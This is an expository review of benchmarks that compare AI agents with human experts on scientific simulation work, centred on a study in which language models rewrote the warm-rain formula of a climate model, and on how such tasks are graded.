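# Benchmarks that compare AI agents with human experts on scientific modelling, and what their ceilings mean

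## What these benchmarks test and how a run works

Benchmarks for scientific modelling are sets of computational tasks with fixed scoring rules that evaluators use to compare AI agents with one another and with human specialists. An agent is a language model that uses tools to write files, run code and call simulators over many steps, without a person directing each one. The tasks come from fields that depend on simulation, such as climate science, fluid dynamics, materials science and geophysics. Evaluators score what each task produces, which may be a tuned model, a finished simulation, or a result computed with one. Modellers have also begun to organise their own tests. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) describes one such initiative, also called BEAMS.

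### Simulations and the work around them

A scientific simulation starts from governing equations, which describe how a system changes over time, such as the equations of fluid motion for air and water. Nobody can solve these equations exactly for a realistic case, so a program called a solver approximates the solution. It typically divides space into cells and time into short steps, then works out each cell's next state from its current state and its neighbours'. Resolution is how fine these divisions are. A finer grid brings the answer closer to the exact solution but takes more computation. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as growing quadratically or cubically with resolution, so halving the cell size can multiply it by four or eight.

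Some processes are too small to resolve on any grid that is practical to run. The cells of a weather or climate model are 5 to 300 kilometres wide, while a typical cumulus cloud is less than a kilometre across. Modellers therefore use an approximate formula, called a parameterization, to estimate the cloud's average effect on the cell from quantities the model does represent. They also have to choose the formula's coefficients, usually by fitting them to observations or to a far more detailed simulation.

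Even setting up a simulation takes training. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) lists what the setup involves in engineering: the governing equations, the boundary conditions (what happens at the edges of the simulated region), the mesh of cells, the solver settings and the numerical schemes. The simulation then needs tuning. According to Cao and colleagues, a specialist whose simulation has failed usually isolates the likely cause and adjusts one parameter at a time, then loses patience after five to ten tries and sweeps through a whole range of values. Replacing part of a model takes even longer. *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (Lamb, 2026) notes that new physical understanding often takes years to reach an Earth system model as a stable, validated formula.

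Specialists also have to judge the output, because a simulation can finish without an error message and still describe the wrong physics, for instance if a load points in the wrong direction. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) therefore presents an agent system for structural analysis that checks every step twice, first for whether the commands execute and then for whether the resulting model represents the intended physics. The paper calls expert time and attention a central bottleneck in simulation-based research and design, and this bottleneck is the main practical motive for handing the work to agents.

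### Three kinds of task

In the simplest kind of task, the agent operates an existing simulator. Cao and colleagues give it a physical scenario and an accuracy requirement and have it choose a parameter such as the grid spacing, which must be fine enough to meet the requirement without wasting computation. Leading models succeeded on 45–62% of tasks with a single guess and 66–81% with up to ten tries, but the runs with up to ten tries were 1.5 to 2.7 times slower than a plain sweep through the possible values. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the job, with 94 tasks from 15 published materials studies. The agent prepares input files, analyses output that the researchers computed in advance, or runs the lighter calculations itself. Given full guidance on method, agents passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of these tasks, depending on the model.

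In a second kind, the agent has to improve a model against data. The simplest version is calibration, which changes only the parameter values. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), an agent proposes parameter values for a simulation of anal cancer, the surrounding software runs the simulation, and the agent sees the remaining errors before it proposes again. *Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026) applies a similar loop to a program that takes far more computation to run. The agent needed less simulation than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search method, in every run, although the researchers left a comparison with a human scientist for later. Calibration is much like operating a simulator, except that the target comes from outside the program, whereas Cao and colleagues check a setting against the same simulator at a finer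 resolution.

More demanding versions let the agent change the formula or the whole method. Lamb had agents rewrite the rain formula of a climate model. A team from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University built *NatureBench* (2026) from 90 published results in Nature-family journals. They removed each paper's method from the materials and tested whether agents could find one that worked as well. The strongest agent matched the published result on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by a clear margin on 17.8%.

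In the third kind of benchmark, the agent must infer the hidden rules of a simulated system. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 small worlds whose physics differs from real physics, for example through invisible particles or forces that reverse over time. The agent places test particles, receives their trajectories, and after a fixed number of rounds submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. To pass a world, it needs a small prediction error on new trajectories and a near-perfect mark for the explanation, which a separate language model grades using a human-written rubric. The best agent passed 26.4% of the worlds in one attempt, and half of them in at least one of five attempts. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent enters a room of balls and boxes and is not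 told to look for an altered law of physics, or that there may be one. Of the twelve models tested, only GPT-6 Astra ever established the altered law, in 16.7% of runs.

### One run from start to finish

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final submission. Anthropic calls it a trial, and other groups call it a rollout or a seed. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives perhaps the clearest description of a run's parts. Its 36 tasks are in AI research and software engineering, but the scientific benchmarks use much the same parts.

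One example is a geophysics task in *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of 134 long tasks from ByteDance's Seed group, many of them outside science. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) sets out the task's rules. The task involves gravity inversion, which means working out the density of underground rock from small differences in gravity at the surface. Many arrangements of rock fit the same measurements, so the method needs a penalty on implausible ones. The agent has to write a program that sets the strength of this penalty automatically.

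Before the run, the evaluators place the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and stopping rules. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Changing the harness may affect the score only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in two harnesses, it passed 85 of 94 tasks in one and 86 in the other, but this result covers only one model on one set of tasks.

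The run begins with an instruction that states the goal, the form of the submission and any prohibitions. In the gravity task, for example, the agent may not fix the penalty by hand or call a ready-made inversion package. The agent works in an isolated computing environment called the workspace, which holds the files, data and software it may use. *NatureBench* has a typical setup, in which the agent can see the task description and input data but not the scoring program or the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues also block internet access and supply offline manuals for the simulation codes.

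Progress is measured from a baseline, which is either a simple method or a working solution that can be improved. Xu and colleagues supply theirs as running code that is correct but deliberately short of what a good engineer would achieve. The compute budget limits the hours, tokens, money, processor time or simulator calls a run may use. Agents have twelve hours for the gravity task, between two and twelve hours for Xu and colleagues' tasks, and ten simulator trials in the longer mode of *SimulCost*.

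Within the budget, the agent reads, edits, runs its program, studies the errors and tries again. *EdgeBench* distinguishes a fast loop, in which the agent tests its program locally any number of times, from a slow loop, in which it submits a candidate to a judge in a separate environment. The judge runs the hidden evaluation and returns a score or a diagnosis. Each cycle of submission and feedback is called a round. In the gravity task, the judge accepts at most one submission every 36 minutes, so the agent can make about twenty in twelve hours.

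Even crude feedback, such as an error log, can help an agent a lot. Shi and Zhang limited how often an agent could call the software on 110 fluid-flow cases. The agent completed 71.8% of the cases when allowed two calls, normally one to build the mesh and one to solve, and 96.4% when allowed ten. It used most of the added calls to read an error log and repair its own mistake, or to carry out preparatory steps that harder cases require.

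The run ends when the agent declares itself finished or the budget runs out. Some protocols count the best submission so far, and others count only the last file. The final score should come from held-out cases, which are data or scenarios that the evaluators have kept from the agent. Development cases are those the agent may use, or get scores on, while it works. The gravity task does not fully separate the two. The agent never sees the judge's scenarios, but it receives scores on them throughout the run and keeps its best submission, so the scenarios affect its search as well as its final score.

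The last step is to compare the agent's score with the expert reference, the score of a solution made by human specialists. Xu and colleagues had engineers and researchers write a solution for every task, which the agent never sees. *NatureBench* uses the published result instead. Evaluators often rescale the raw score so that the baseline counts as 0 and the reference as 1. They also repeat the procedure, because a model's output varies from run to run. In *AutoLab*, the leading model averaged 0.68 over three runs per task, or 0.76 when counting only its best run on each task.

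### Why it matters where agents stop

Older tests of scientific ability consist of questions with known answers. Wiemann and colleagues report that on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions, specialists with doctorates score 65–74% and current models score over 90%. Cao and colleagues point out that typical science question sets go no further than problems with a closed-form solution that a person could calculate by hand. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate tests of coding and scientific understanding do not show whether an agent can combine the two. Scores on these older tests depend mostly on the model and the questions, while the result of an agent's run also depends on the tools, the time allowed, the feedback and the solution that the evaluators chose for comparison.

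A research group short of specialists wants to know which modelling work it can delegate and how much checking the rest will need. People who assess AI risk look at similar tasks for signs of recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that build better AI systems. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks in which agents improve models, algorithms or computing systems as an early window into this prospect. Its evidence comes from AI research and engineering. Scientific tasks are less directly relevant, but they show how far an agent can get through technical work unsupervised.

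Both groups tend to look first at the score ceiling, the highest score that any tested agent reached under a stated protocol. *EdgeBench* uses the word for something else. Its authors average the best score so far over many tasks and fit a curve to it,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the time spent, t_mid the time at which the curve reaches half its final height, and β the steepness of the rise. They call S_max the attainable ceiling. It is an extrapolation to unlimited time, and no agent need have reached it.

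A model's benchmark score can understate what it is able to do. Wiemann and colleagues ran their two strongest models at default reasoning settings and ask readers to treat the scores as a lower bound. More elicitation (effort by evaluators to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and budget) might have raised them. In Yang and colleagues' room, GPT-6 Astra reached 16.7%. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help, because the agent stopped on its own after about 40. Telling it that physical laws might be altered, with a clue about where to look, raised the rate to 28.6%. That is five more successful runs out of 42, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it suggests that difficulty deciding what to investigate caused part of the shortfall.

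Models with similar scores can also have different weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.652, but GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code, while Gemini was better at keeping its gains.

When the best agent stops at some score, the limit may be the agent's ability. It may equally be the protocol, if the budget or the harness cut the work short; the reference, if the expert solution was weak or nearly unbeatable; or the metric, if it can't go any higher or doesn't register a real improvement.

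## A complete example: agents rewriting the rain formula of a climate model

All four of these limits appear in one study that is small enough to describe in full. In November 2026 Lamb, who works on Earth system models at Columbia University, had ten language models write formulas for how cloud droplets turn into rain. Lamb compared these with formulas that cloud physicists have published since 1969. Of the 100 formulas that the language models refined with feedback, 19 matched detailed simulations more closely than the best published formula. After Lamb refitted that published formula's coefficients to the same kind of simulations, only two of the 100 still did better.

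### How a model turns cloud into rain

Cloud droplets of different sizes fall at different speeds, so they collide, and some merge. Over tens of minutes this can turn a cloud of tiny droplets into rain. A cubic metre of cloud can hold a hundred million droplets, too many for a weather or climate model to track individually. Many models instead keep four numbers for each grid cell: the mass of cloud water, the mass of rain water, the number of cloud droplets and the number of raindrops. The usual threshold between a cloud droplet and a raindrop is a mass of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms, or a radius of about 40 micrometres. *Parameterizing Lagrangian Cloud Microphysics using Machine Learning* (Sharma, 2025) also uses this threshold.

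Four rates describe how these numbers change. Autoconversion is the rate at which cloud droplets collide with each other and form raindrops. Accretion is the rate at which existing raindrops sweep up cloud droplets. The other two rates cover mergers that do not cross the border, cloud droplet with cloud droplet and raindrop with raindrop. These are called self-collection, and they reduce the number of drops without moving any water between cloud and rain. If L_c is the mass of cloud water per cubic metre and L_r the mass of rain water, then

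dL_c/dt = −(autoconversion + accretion)

dL_r/dt = +(autoconversion + accretion)

The rain gains exactly what the cloud loses. The difficulty lies in finding formulas for the rates, and a full set of such formulas is called a scheme. The scheme at the centre of the study is one that Axel Seifert and Klaus Beheng published in 2001. Its two main rates are

autoconversion = C × L_c² × x_c² × [1 + Φ(τ)/(1 − τ)²]

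accretion = k × L_c × L_r × [τ/(τ + 0.0005)]⁴

where C and k are constants, x_c is the average mass of a cloud droplet and τ is the fraction of the water that is already rain. The function Φ speeds up autoconversion once some rain exists, and the last factor in the accretion formula acts as a brake while rain is very scarce. Since x_c is the cloud mass divided by the number of droplets, a cloud with twice the water in the same number of droplets starts to produce rain 16 times as fast. The same water spread over twice as many droplets produces it at a quarter of the rate. Seifert (2026), in *Universal ordinary differential equations and the parameterization of warm-rain processes*, names nine weather and cloud models that include the scheme.

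No scheme of this kind can be exact, because two clouds can have the same four numbers but a different spread of droplet sizes, and so start to rain at different times. *Potential and Limitations of Machine Learning for Modeling Warm‐Rain Cloud Microphysical Processes* (Seifert and Rasp, 2020) describes this problem in neural networks trained on the four rates. The networks predicted each rate well, but did worse than an established scheme over a whole run. Seifert and Rasp attribute this partly to their methods and partly to the four-number description itself. The lowest error that any formula could reach in such a test is therefore above zero, but its value is unknown.

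### Detailed simulations as the truth

Instruments cannot yet follow droplet collisions inside a real cloud over time, so Lamb used a more detailed simulation, McSnow, as the truth. McSnow tracks "superdroplets", each of which stands for many real droplets of similar size, and selects at random which of them collide. It is too slow for a climate model but needs fewer simplifying assumptions. The data came from *SuperdropNet* (Sharma and Greenberg, 2024), which used them to train a neural network of the same name. The 819 starting conditions combine 13 amounts of water, seven average droplet radii from 9 to 15 micrometres and nine shapes of the size distribution. Because the collisions are random, McSnow ran each case 100 times, and the study uses the average.

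Of the 819 cases, 719 were available for fitting and feedback, and 100 were held out for the final score. Sharma picked the 100 at random from the same grid of conditions, so most of them have close neighbours among the other 719. The score therefore measures how well a formula works within this range and gives little information about conditions outside it. Some of the cases are also unrealistic. In the driest ones, rain can take more than 12 hours to form, and Sharma notes that evaporation would typically prevent such rain in a real cloud.

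Lamb reports three measures of error, each as the median over the 100 held-out cases:

- The rain-mass error compares the whole curve of rain mass over time with the simulated curve. It is ‖predicted − true‖ / ‖true‖, so 0 is a perfect match.
- The onset error is the number of minutes by which a formula misses the moment when 10% of the cloud water has become rain.
- The percentage error takes the error at each time step as a share of the true rain mass at that step, and averages over the run. An error of half the true value counts the same in the first trace of rain as in a downpour.

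### Translating old formulas and inventing new ones

For part of the work, an expert directed Claude Opus 4.8 and corrected the code it wrote. They first translated four published schemes into JAX, a Python library that can compute how a result changes with each coefficient. The four were the Seifert–Beheng scheme, Kessler's (1969), Berry and Reinhardt's (1974), and Khairoutdinov and Kogan's (2000). The translation took five prompts and about half an hour.

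Rebuilding published neural networks took longer. Rebuilding the networks of Seifert and Rasp took 25 prompts and 4.0 hours, and the copy behaved much like the original. SuperdropNet took 36 prompts and 7.1 hours, but the copy fell short of the published accuracy over full runs, mainly because the training procedure was hard to reproduce. A new design, a neural network with built-in physical constraints, took the most effort. After 131 prompts and 22 hours, it was still less accurate than several existing schemes.

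The unattended experiments used ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the translation task, a model received a standard prompt, a PDF of the original publication and a description of the interface its code had to fit, and had one attempt without feedback. Lamb repeated this ten times for each scheme and model, making 400 calls, and checked whether the code ran, allowed automatic differentiation, conserved mass and stayed stable for six simulated hours. The code passed all the checks in 99 of 100 calls for Kessler's scheme, 94 for Khairoutdinov and Kogan's, 85 for Seifert and Beheng's, and 74 for Berry and Reinhardt's.

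The models received Parts I and II of Berry and Reinhardt's series, but the rate equations are in Part IV. Lamb points out that this partly explains the scheme's low pass rate. A model could still pass every check without having seen the equations, and there were 74 passes, because none of the checks tests whether the code computes the right rates. A separate comparison tested accuracy, but its standard for this scheme was a simplified version of Seifert and Beheng's formulas, so a model that knew the Part IV equations from its training could have lost accuracy by using them.

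For the invention task, each model received a small sample of McSnow results, a list of input variables and a set of physical and computational requirements. It wrote ten candidate formulas in one attempt each, and developed ten more over four rounds, with feedback from training simulations after each round. Feedback lowered the median rain-mass error for eight of the ten models, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one, and ten candidates per condition is a small sample. If feedback had no effect, eight or more of ten models would still improve in about one in 18 such experiments, so the result suggests a benefit but doesn't establish one. For half of the models, the best of four independent attempts without feedback was at least as good as the median candidate refined with it. The choice of model made a larger difference than the choice between one attempt and four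 rounds.

Lamb then gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, five searches of twelve rounds each. Both did better than with four rounds, so the four-round scores show only what the models achieved in a short search. Gemini gained more, since its shorter searches had often ended without a working formula. Its default settings, which allowed almost no reasoning before each answer, may partly explain those weak early results. Cost was hardly an obstacle to longer searches. At list prices, all the unattended experiments together cost about $117, and the four-round searches for all ten models cost $51.

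### The published formula and the retuned one

Of the 100 candidates, 19 beat the published Seifert–Beheng scheme on rain-mass error. Seven of those were among the ten from Claude Opus 5.5, and the remaining 12 were among the 90 from the other nine models.

These comparisons favour the agents, which had examples from McSnow and, in the refined searches, feedback from it. The published schemes were not fitted to McSnow. Seifert and Beheng took their main constants from an approximate rule for how often drops of given sizes collide, whereas McSnow uses a more detailed one. Khairoutdinov and Kogan fitted their formulas to simulations of one type of cloud, the low sheets that form over the ocean. Seifert also counts their scheme among those that try to allow for variation in the cloud within a grid cell, which does not help in a test that uses a uniform box.

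Lamb refitted all four published schemes to the 719 training cases to separate the effect of each formula's form from that of its coefficients. The table gives the schemes' overall loss (a combined error, lower is better) on the 100 held-out cases.

| Scheme | Coefficients refitted | Loss as published | Loss after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, 1969 | 4 | 3.99 | 0.78 |
| Berry and Reinhardt, 1974 (simplified form) | 3 | 2.30 | 0.74 |
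| Khairoutdinov and Kogan, 2000 | 6 | 6.02 | 0.63 |
| Seifert and Beheng, 2001 | 8 | 1.46 | 0.27 |

After retuning, even Kessler's scheme, the oldest and simplest, has about half the loss of the Seifert–Beheng scheme with its published coefficients. Anyone with the training data can therefore beat the published version on this measure by fitting four numbers in a formula from 1969. The retuned Seifert–Beheng scheme is a much better baseline for judging whether an agent has found a better formula.

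The next table sets both versions beside the best agent formula, which came from Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure on held-out cases | Seifert–Beheng, published | Seifert–Beheng, retuned | Best agent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain-mass error | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Onset error (minutes) | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Percentage error in rain mass | 191 | 47 | 48 |

The agent's formula cuts the onset error of the published scheme by 2.2 minutes, but retuning the scheme's coefficients alone cuts it by 1.7. Retuning also accounts for four-fifths of the reduction in rain-mass error. On percentage error, the agent's formula is no better than the retuned scheme. The two need almost the same amount of computation, at 67 and 66 arithmetic operations per step. Even an imperfect copy of SuperdropNet predicted the timing of rain best of all, so the ranking depends on which error is measured as well as on how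 the coefficients are tuned.

Retuning moved some coefficients far from their original values. The mass of a newly formed raindrop rose twelvefold, and one constant in Φ went from 600 to about 25,000. Changes this large suggest that the fit compensates for errors elsewhere in the scheme and may not carry over to other conditions. The held-out loss would not reveal this problem, because the held-out cases come from the same grid as the training cases.

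But the comparison also put the agent's formula at a disadvantage. Lamb reports retuned results only for the four published schemes, while the agent's formula kept the coefficients the model had settled on during its search, after seeing a small sample of the data. Retuning it with the same fitting procedure might well have widened its lead, and would have given a cleaner comparison between the two forms.

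### What the best agent formula changed

The winning formula is a modified Seifert–Beheng scheme. Claude kept the L_c² × x_c² part of autoconversion and replaced the correction that depends on the rain fraction. The new correction is a constant plus

τ / [1 + (τ/0.000073)^0.6]

which grows in proportion to τ at first and then more slowly, roughly as τ^0.4. In the accretion formula, Claude removed the brake for scarce rain and put in a weak dependence on the average mass of a cloud droplet. It also changed how the scheme counts drops, and roughly doubled the mass of a new raindrop.

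Seifert, who co-developed the original scheme, had revised it in a similar direction two months earlier. He trained a small neural network on superdroplet simulations and examined the rates it had learned. The 2001 scheme turned out to overestimate autoconversion when there is very little rain, and the brake on accretion mainly makes up for that. The overestimate may also explain the published scheme's percentage error of 191, since that measure gives full weight to the first traces of rain. The revised scheme drops the brake and starts with much less autoconversion, which grows at first as about τ^0.83 and later as about τ^0.26.

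Claude's formula has the same general shape and also lacks the brake, although its curve bends at a rain fraction about a hundred times smaller. The resemblance is some evidence that the agent corrected a real defect rather than just fitting a curve to the test data. It may not have found the defect unaided, because Seifert says the overestimate was already evident in the 2020 work with Rasp, which could have been in the model's training data. Lamb leaves open whether agents can produce better physics or mainly recombine existing ideas, and this formula is consistent with both.

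Human experts have revised their scheme since 2001, but the revised version would not necessarily have been harder for the agents to beat. It follows the early growth of rain more closely, but the 2001 version often has better timing for small droplets, which are what the 819 cases contain. In one case with an average radius of 11 micrometres, half the cloud water became rain after 92.7 minutes in the detailed simulation, 91.6 in the 2001 scheme and 76.3 in the revised one.

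### No live experts, and a winner picked by its test score

No one competed directly with the agents. The human side of the comparison consists of formulas written for other purposes, a refit of their coefficients, and one supervisor who spent most of the recorded hours on neural networks, so the study doesn't show how well a cloud physicist would do with the same small sample and four rounds of feedback. The retuned scheme might be easier or harder to beat than such a person. Two specialists carefully worked out its form, and its coefficients draw on all 719 training cases, but nobody could change the form in response to the errors. This makes the scheme a useful reference for judging a new formula but a poor measure of human skill at the task, and the choice between those two aims affects every benchmark of this kind.

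The supervised work took 22 hours and produced a less accurate model than the best unattended search. This difference cannot be attributed to the supervision, because the supervised work also used an older Claude model and aimed at a neural network instead of a short formula.

Another doubt is that the two winners may have been partly lucky. The searches did not use the held-out cases for feedback or to choose between candidates. But the two winners were then picked from the 100 candidates by their scores on those cases, and the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Their lead over the retuned scheme is small, at 0.16 against 0.18.

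Luck probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Both winners came from Claude Opus 5.5, which produced by far the most candidates that beat the published scheme, and the best of its five twelve-round searches also beat the retuned version. Scoring the formulas once on a new batch of McSnow cases would give a better estimate of the lead. Cases with larger droplets or more water than the original grid covers would also test which holds up better outside that range, the agent's formula or the retuned coefficients.

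### From a box of air to a climate model

Every score so far comes from a simulated box of 2,500 cubic metres in which droplets only collide, with no air movement, evaporation or rain falling out. Lamb warns that inside a full model, interactions with other processes may amplify small errors or change the ranking of the schemes. The Seifert–Beheng scheme does not account for variation in the cloud within a grid cell, and Seifert considers it less suitable for coarse climate models without additional work. An agent's formula that keeps the same basic form and is fitted to data from a uniform box is likely to share this limitation.

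*Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) supports the warning with evidence from machine-learned components. It followed up a public competition in which about 700 teams built neural networks to replace the small-scale physics of a climate model. Hundreds of teams beat the strongest baseline when the networks ran on their own. The researchers then coupled designs based on the five winning entries to the climate model, and none beat the earlier benchmark on every measure. Adding input variables improved every design in isolation, but after coupling it improved some and made others worse. These networks replace far more of a model than a rain formula does, so the risk for a short formula may be smaller.

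SuperdropNet is a closer case because it learned from the same simulations. Keil, Arnold and Sharma (2026), in *Coupling ICON with a Machine Learning Emulator for Cloud Microphsysics*, ran it inside ICON, a weather and climate model, on a 10-kilometre grid. Conditions outside the training range set off feedback loops that threatened the simulation's long-term stability, so the team had to add physical constraints. Average rainfall was then similar to that of the usual scheme, but cloud turned to rain faster, which changed the amount of cloud water, the size of the raindrops and the radiation budget. In an earlier test with a single simulated cloud, Sharma had found that the same network delayed the rain. The direction of the effect can apparently depend on the surrounding model.

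It is also unclear how to score a rain formula in such a setting. Sharma could not say whether SuperdropNet had made ICON more accurate, because ICON cannot run superdroplets and so there was no detailed solution to compare with. Lamb proposes moving up in stages, from the box to a single column of air, then to simpler climate models and finally to a full one. *legoESM* (Gentine, Balwada and colleagues, 2026), which Lamb co-authored, describes one candidate for the later stages, a model built largely with coding agents. The model is written in JAX, like the formulas in the study, and users can already choose among more than 160 parameterizations and swap one without rewriting the rest.

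## How scientific modelling work is turned into tasks that can be graded

Lamb's rain formulas were easy to grade because a detailed simulation supplied the true rain mass at every moment. Most modelling work has no such answer. A specialist may spend weeks deciding what to simulate, which approximations to accept and whether to trust the output, and another specialist could reasonably decide differently. To turn this work into a graded task, evaluators make some of these choices in advance and check a product that a program can measure. Every such task leaves out part of the work, and a badly designed one can lower the scores of agents that did nothing wrong.

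### A tolerance around a published value

The simplest grader compares an agent's numerical answer with a published value. Lei and colleagues used this method to test MarkovSim, their agent system for structural analysis, on six problems. Four came from collections that engineers use to check finite-element software, which divides a structure into small elements and computes how it deforms. The other two came from an earlier benchmark for agents. For each problem, the agent must compute one quantity, such as the stress at a given point, and a run passes if the answer is within 10% of the published value.

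The window is this wide because the published values depend on a particular solver, element type and mesh, and a sound model that differs in these choices can be several per cent off. In the experience of Lei and colleagues, sound models fall well inside the window and models with real errors fall far outside it.

MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs. Its three runs on a tapered beam gave stresses 7.0 to 7.8% above the published value, and one run on an elliptic membrane was 5.1% below. With a 5% tolerance, all four would have failed, leaving 12 passes.

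One of the two failed runs produced no result, and the other reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign, an error of 198%. That single wrong number is weak evidence that 10% is the right threshold. A difference in mesh or element type could explain why the beam's error was almost the same in all three runs, but so could a modelling mistake that the agent made every time. Refining the mesh or solving the problem in a second program would help to distinguish between these explanations.

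This kind of grading takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. But it only works for problems that someone has already solved, and it reduces a whole model to one number, so a model with two mistakes that cancel out would pass.

### Simulations run in advance

Many materials simulations take hours or days, and a benchmark normally has to repeat them for every agent and every run. Some benchmarks leave such work out. Others include it, and one that Zhang and colleagues cite allows each run up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours. For CompMat-Bench, Zhang and colleagues ran the long simulations once themselves, so the benchmark can include this work without repeating them for every run.

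The researchers began with 1,912 journal articles and kept studies that compute something checkable about a real material and that they had the resources to reproduce in part. They excluded studies whose main contribution is a new idea or concept. They chose 14 of the remaining 72 and added one they had used as a pilot. A language model split each study into steps, and the researchers checked these against the paper. Of the 65 steps they used, 30 need a computing cluster. Each of these 30 typically became two tasks, one preparing the input files and one analysing the output. The result was 30 preparation tasks, 29 analysis tasks and 35 lighter calculations.

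The reference answers come from the researchers' own reproduction of the papers' results. They sometimes differ from the published answers, mostly because the papers leave out some inputs, which the researchers had to choose. An agent graded against the published number could therefore fail because it lacked a setting the paper never mentions. Grading against the reproduction avoids this problem but makes the researchers' choices part of the standard.

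A submission passes a task only if it meets every check for that task. There are 1,191 checks across all tasks. More than half accept a range of values, by default within 10% of the reference value. Others cover only the settings that matter to the study's claim, or accept physically equivalent answers, such as a crystal shifted in space. Only 105 require an exact match.

This method mainly removes feedback from the simulation. Preparing inputs was the hardest kind of task for the four agents the paper analyses most closely. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 77% of the preparation tasks and about 97% of each of the other two kinds. Zhang and colleagues classified the failures of three models on single tasks and found that all 18 errors in using the software were in preparation tasks. In these tasks, the agent sees no error message because nobody runs its files.

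Ready-made output can also make the work too easy, since the agent never has to notice that a simulation has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw agents miss such problems in a longer task on the magnetism of chromium nitride, in which the agents ran everything themselves. In nine of the 15 failing runs, the agent carried on even though unsuitable settings had produced a clear warning sign in its output, either values four to eight times those of successful runs or a calculation that did not converge.

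### The same target with less guidance

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the agents depend on being told the method, by comparing full and reduced prompts. A full prompt gives the scientific target, the inputs, the method and the required output. The reduced prompt drops any guidance on method that the grader does not check. In a task about how vibrations cross from silicon into germanium, for example, the reduced prompt keeps the data file, the required accuracy and the definitions of the quantities, but does not name the technique or explain its conventions. The comparison uses 52 of the 94 tasks, because the other 42 had no such guidance to remove.

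The researchers also varied task length by joining tasks from eight of the studies into workflows of three or four stages. The agent had to run every calculation itself within five hours and was graded only on its final results. Each agent tried each workflow three times with full guidance and three times with reduced guidance. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, out of 52 for single tasks and 24 for workflows.

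| Model | Single tasks, full guidance | Single tasks, reduced | Workflows, full guidance | Workflows, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94 | 94 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 88 | 92 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90 | 83 | 79 | 54 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65 | 60 | 67 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63 | 54 | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62 | 60 | 54 | 33 |

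Neither reduced guidance nor longer tasks alone did much harm to the top three models, but with both together each model lost three or four of 24 workflow runs. That is a small loss for any one model, but all three got worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 7 points from reduced guidance, 11 from longer tasks and 36 from both together. An agent that executes a method well when told which one to use can evidently still struggle to plan a long calculation on its own.

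The effect of guidance is easier to trust than the effect of length, because the tasks and graders stayed the same. Single tasks and workflows differ in several ways besides length. The workflows cover fewer studies, have their own time limit, and let the agent see error messages and correct its files, which may hide some of the difficulty that length adds. Qwen3.8-Max ran out of time in 23 of its 27 failed workflow runs, so its low scores there may reflect its speed more than its ability to do the physics. Time also mattered in single tasks, where Gemini 4 Carbon passed 59 of the 94 within the usual hour, and 86 after the researchers allowed two and a half hours for the 34 it had not finished.

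Single tasks ranked the seven models in nearly the same order as the workflows did (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.92) and used about 2% of the computing. They are therefore an efficient way to compare agents, but they do not predict well how often an agent would complete the whole job with less instruction.

### Physical requirements that come before accuracy

A model can fit its test data closely and still be useless. *MLIPilot* (Osaro, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) had agents improve the training of machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them far faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation can. In a simulation of isolated atoms, the total energy should stay constant. If small errors in the network make the energy drift, the atoms soon move in ways that real atoms could not.

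The grader divides each measured error x by its target t, caps the ratio at a value c and takes a weighted average:

S = Σ w × min(x/t, c) / Σ w

A score of 1 means that the model exactly meets its targets on average, and lower is better. For simulation speed, where higher is better, the ratio is t/x. The score counts only if the model also passes a set of gates. The model fails if its energy error, force error or drift is more than four times the target, however good its other results are.

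In one run on small organic molecules, GPT-5.5 lengthened the training to 500 passes through the data. The energy error fell from 21.9 to 19.6 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, and the force error also fell. But the drift rose from 0.18 to 6.59, above the limit of 4, and the grader rejected the change. Osaro and colleagues present this as the kind of failure that gates are meant to catch. However, the change would have been rejected without the gate, because drift also counts in the weighted score, which worsened from 1.49 to 2.24. A gate makes a difference when good results elsewhere outweigh a physical failure in the score. In this run, the gate changed the outcome only at the start, when it kept the default model from becoming the first accepted version.

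The choice of weights can also decide which candidate scores highest. GPT-5.5's last candidate had lower energy and force errors than its top-scoring one, but scored 0.831 rather than 0.833 because it drifted more, even though its drift was less than half the target. Such a gap is too small to rank two models. On a second dataset, of copper crystals, the score moved from 0.401 to 0.536 when apparently only the random seed changed. Osaro and colleagues acknowledge that the factor of four in the gates is also a rule of thumb.

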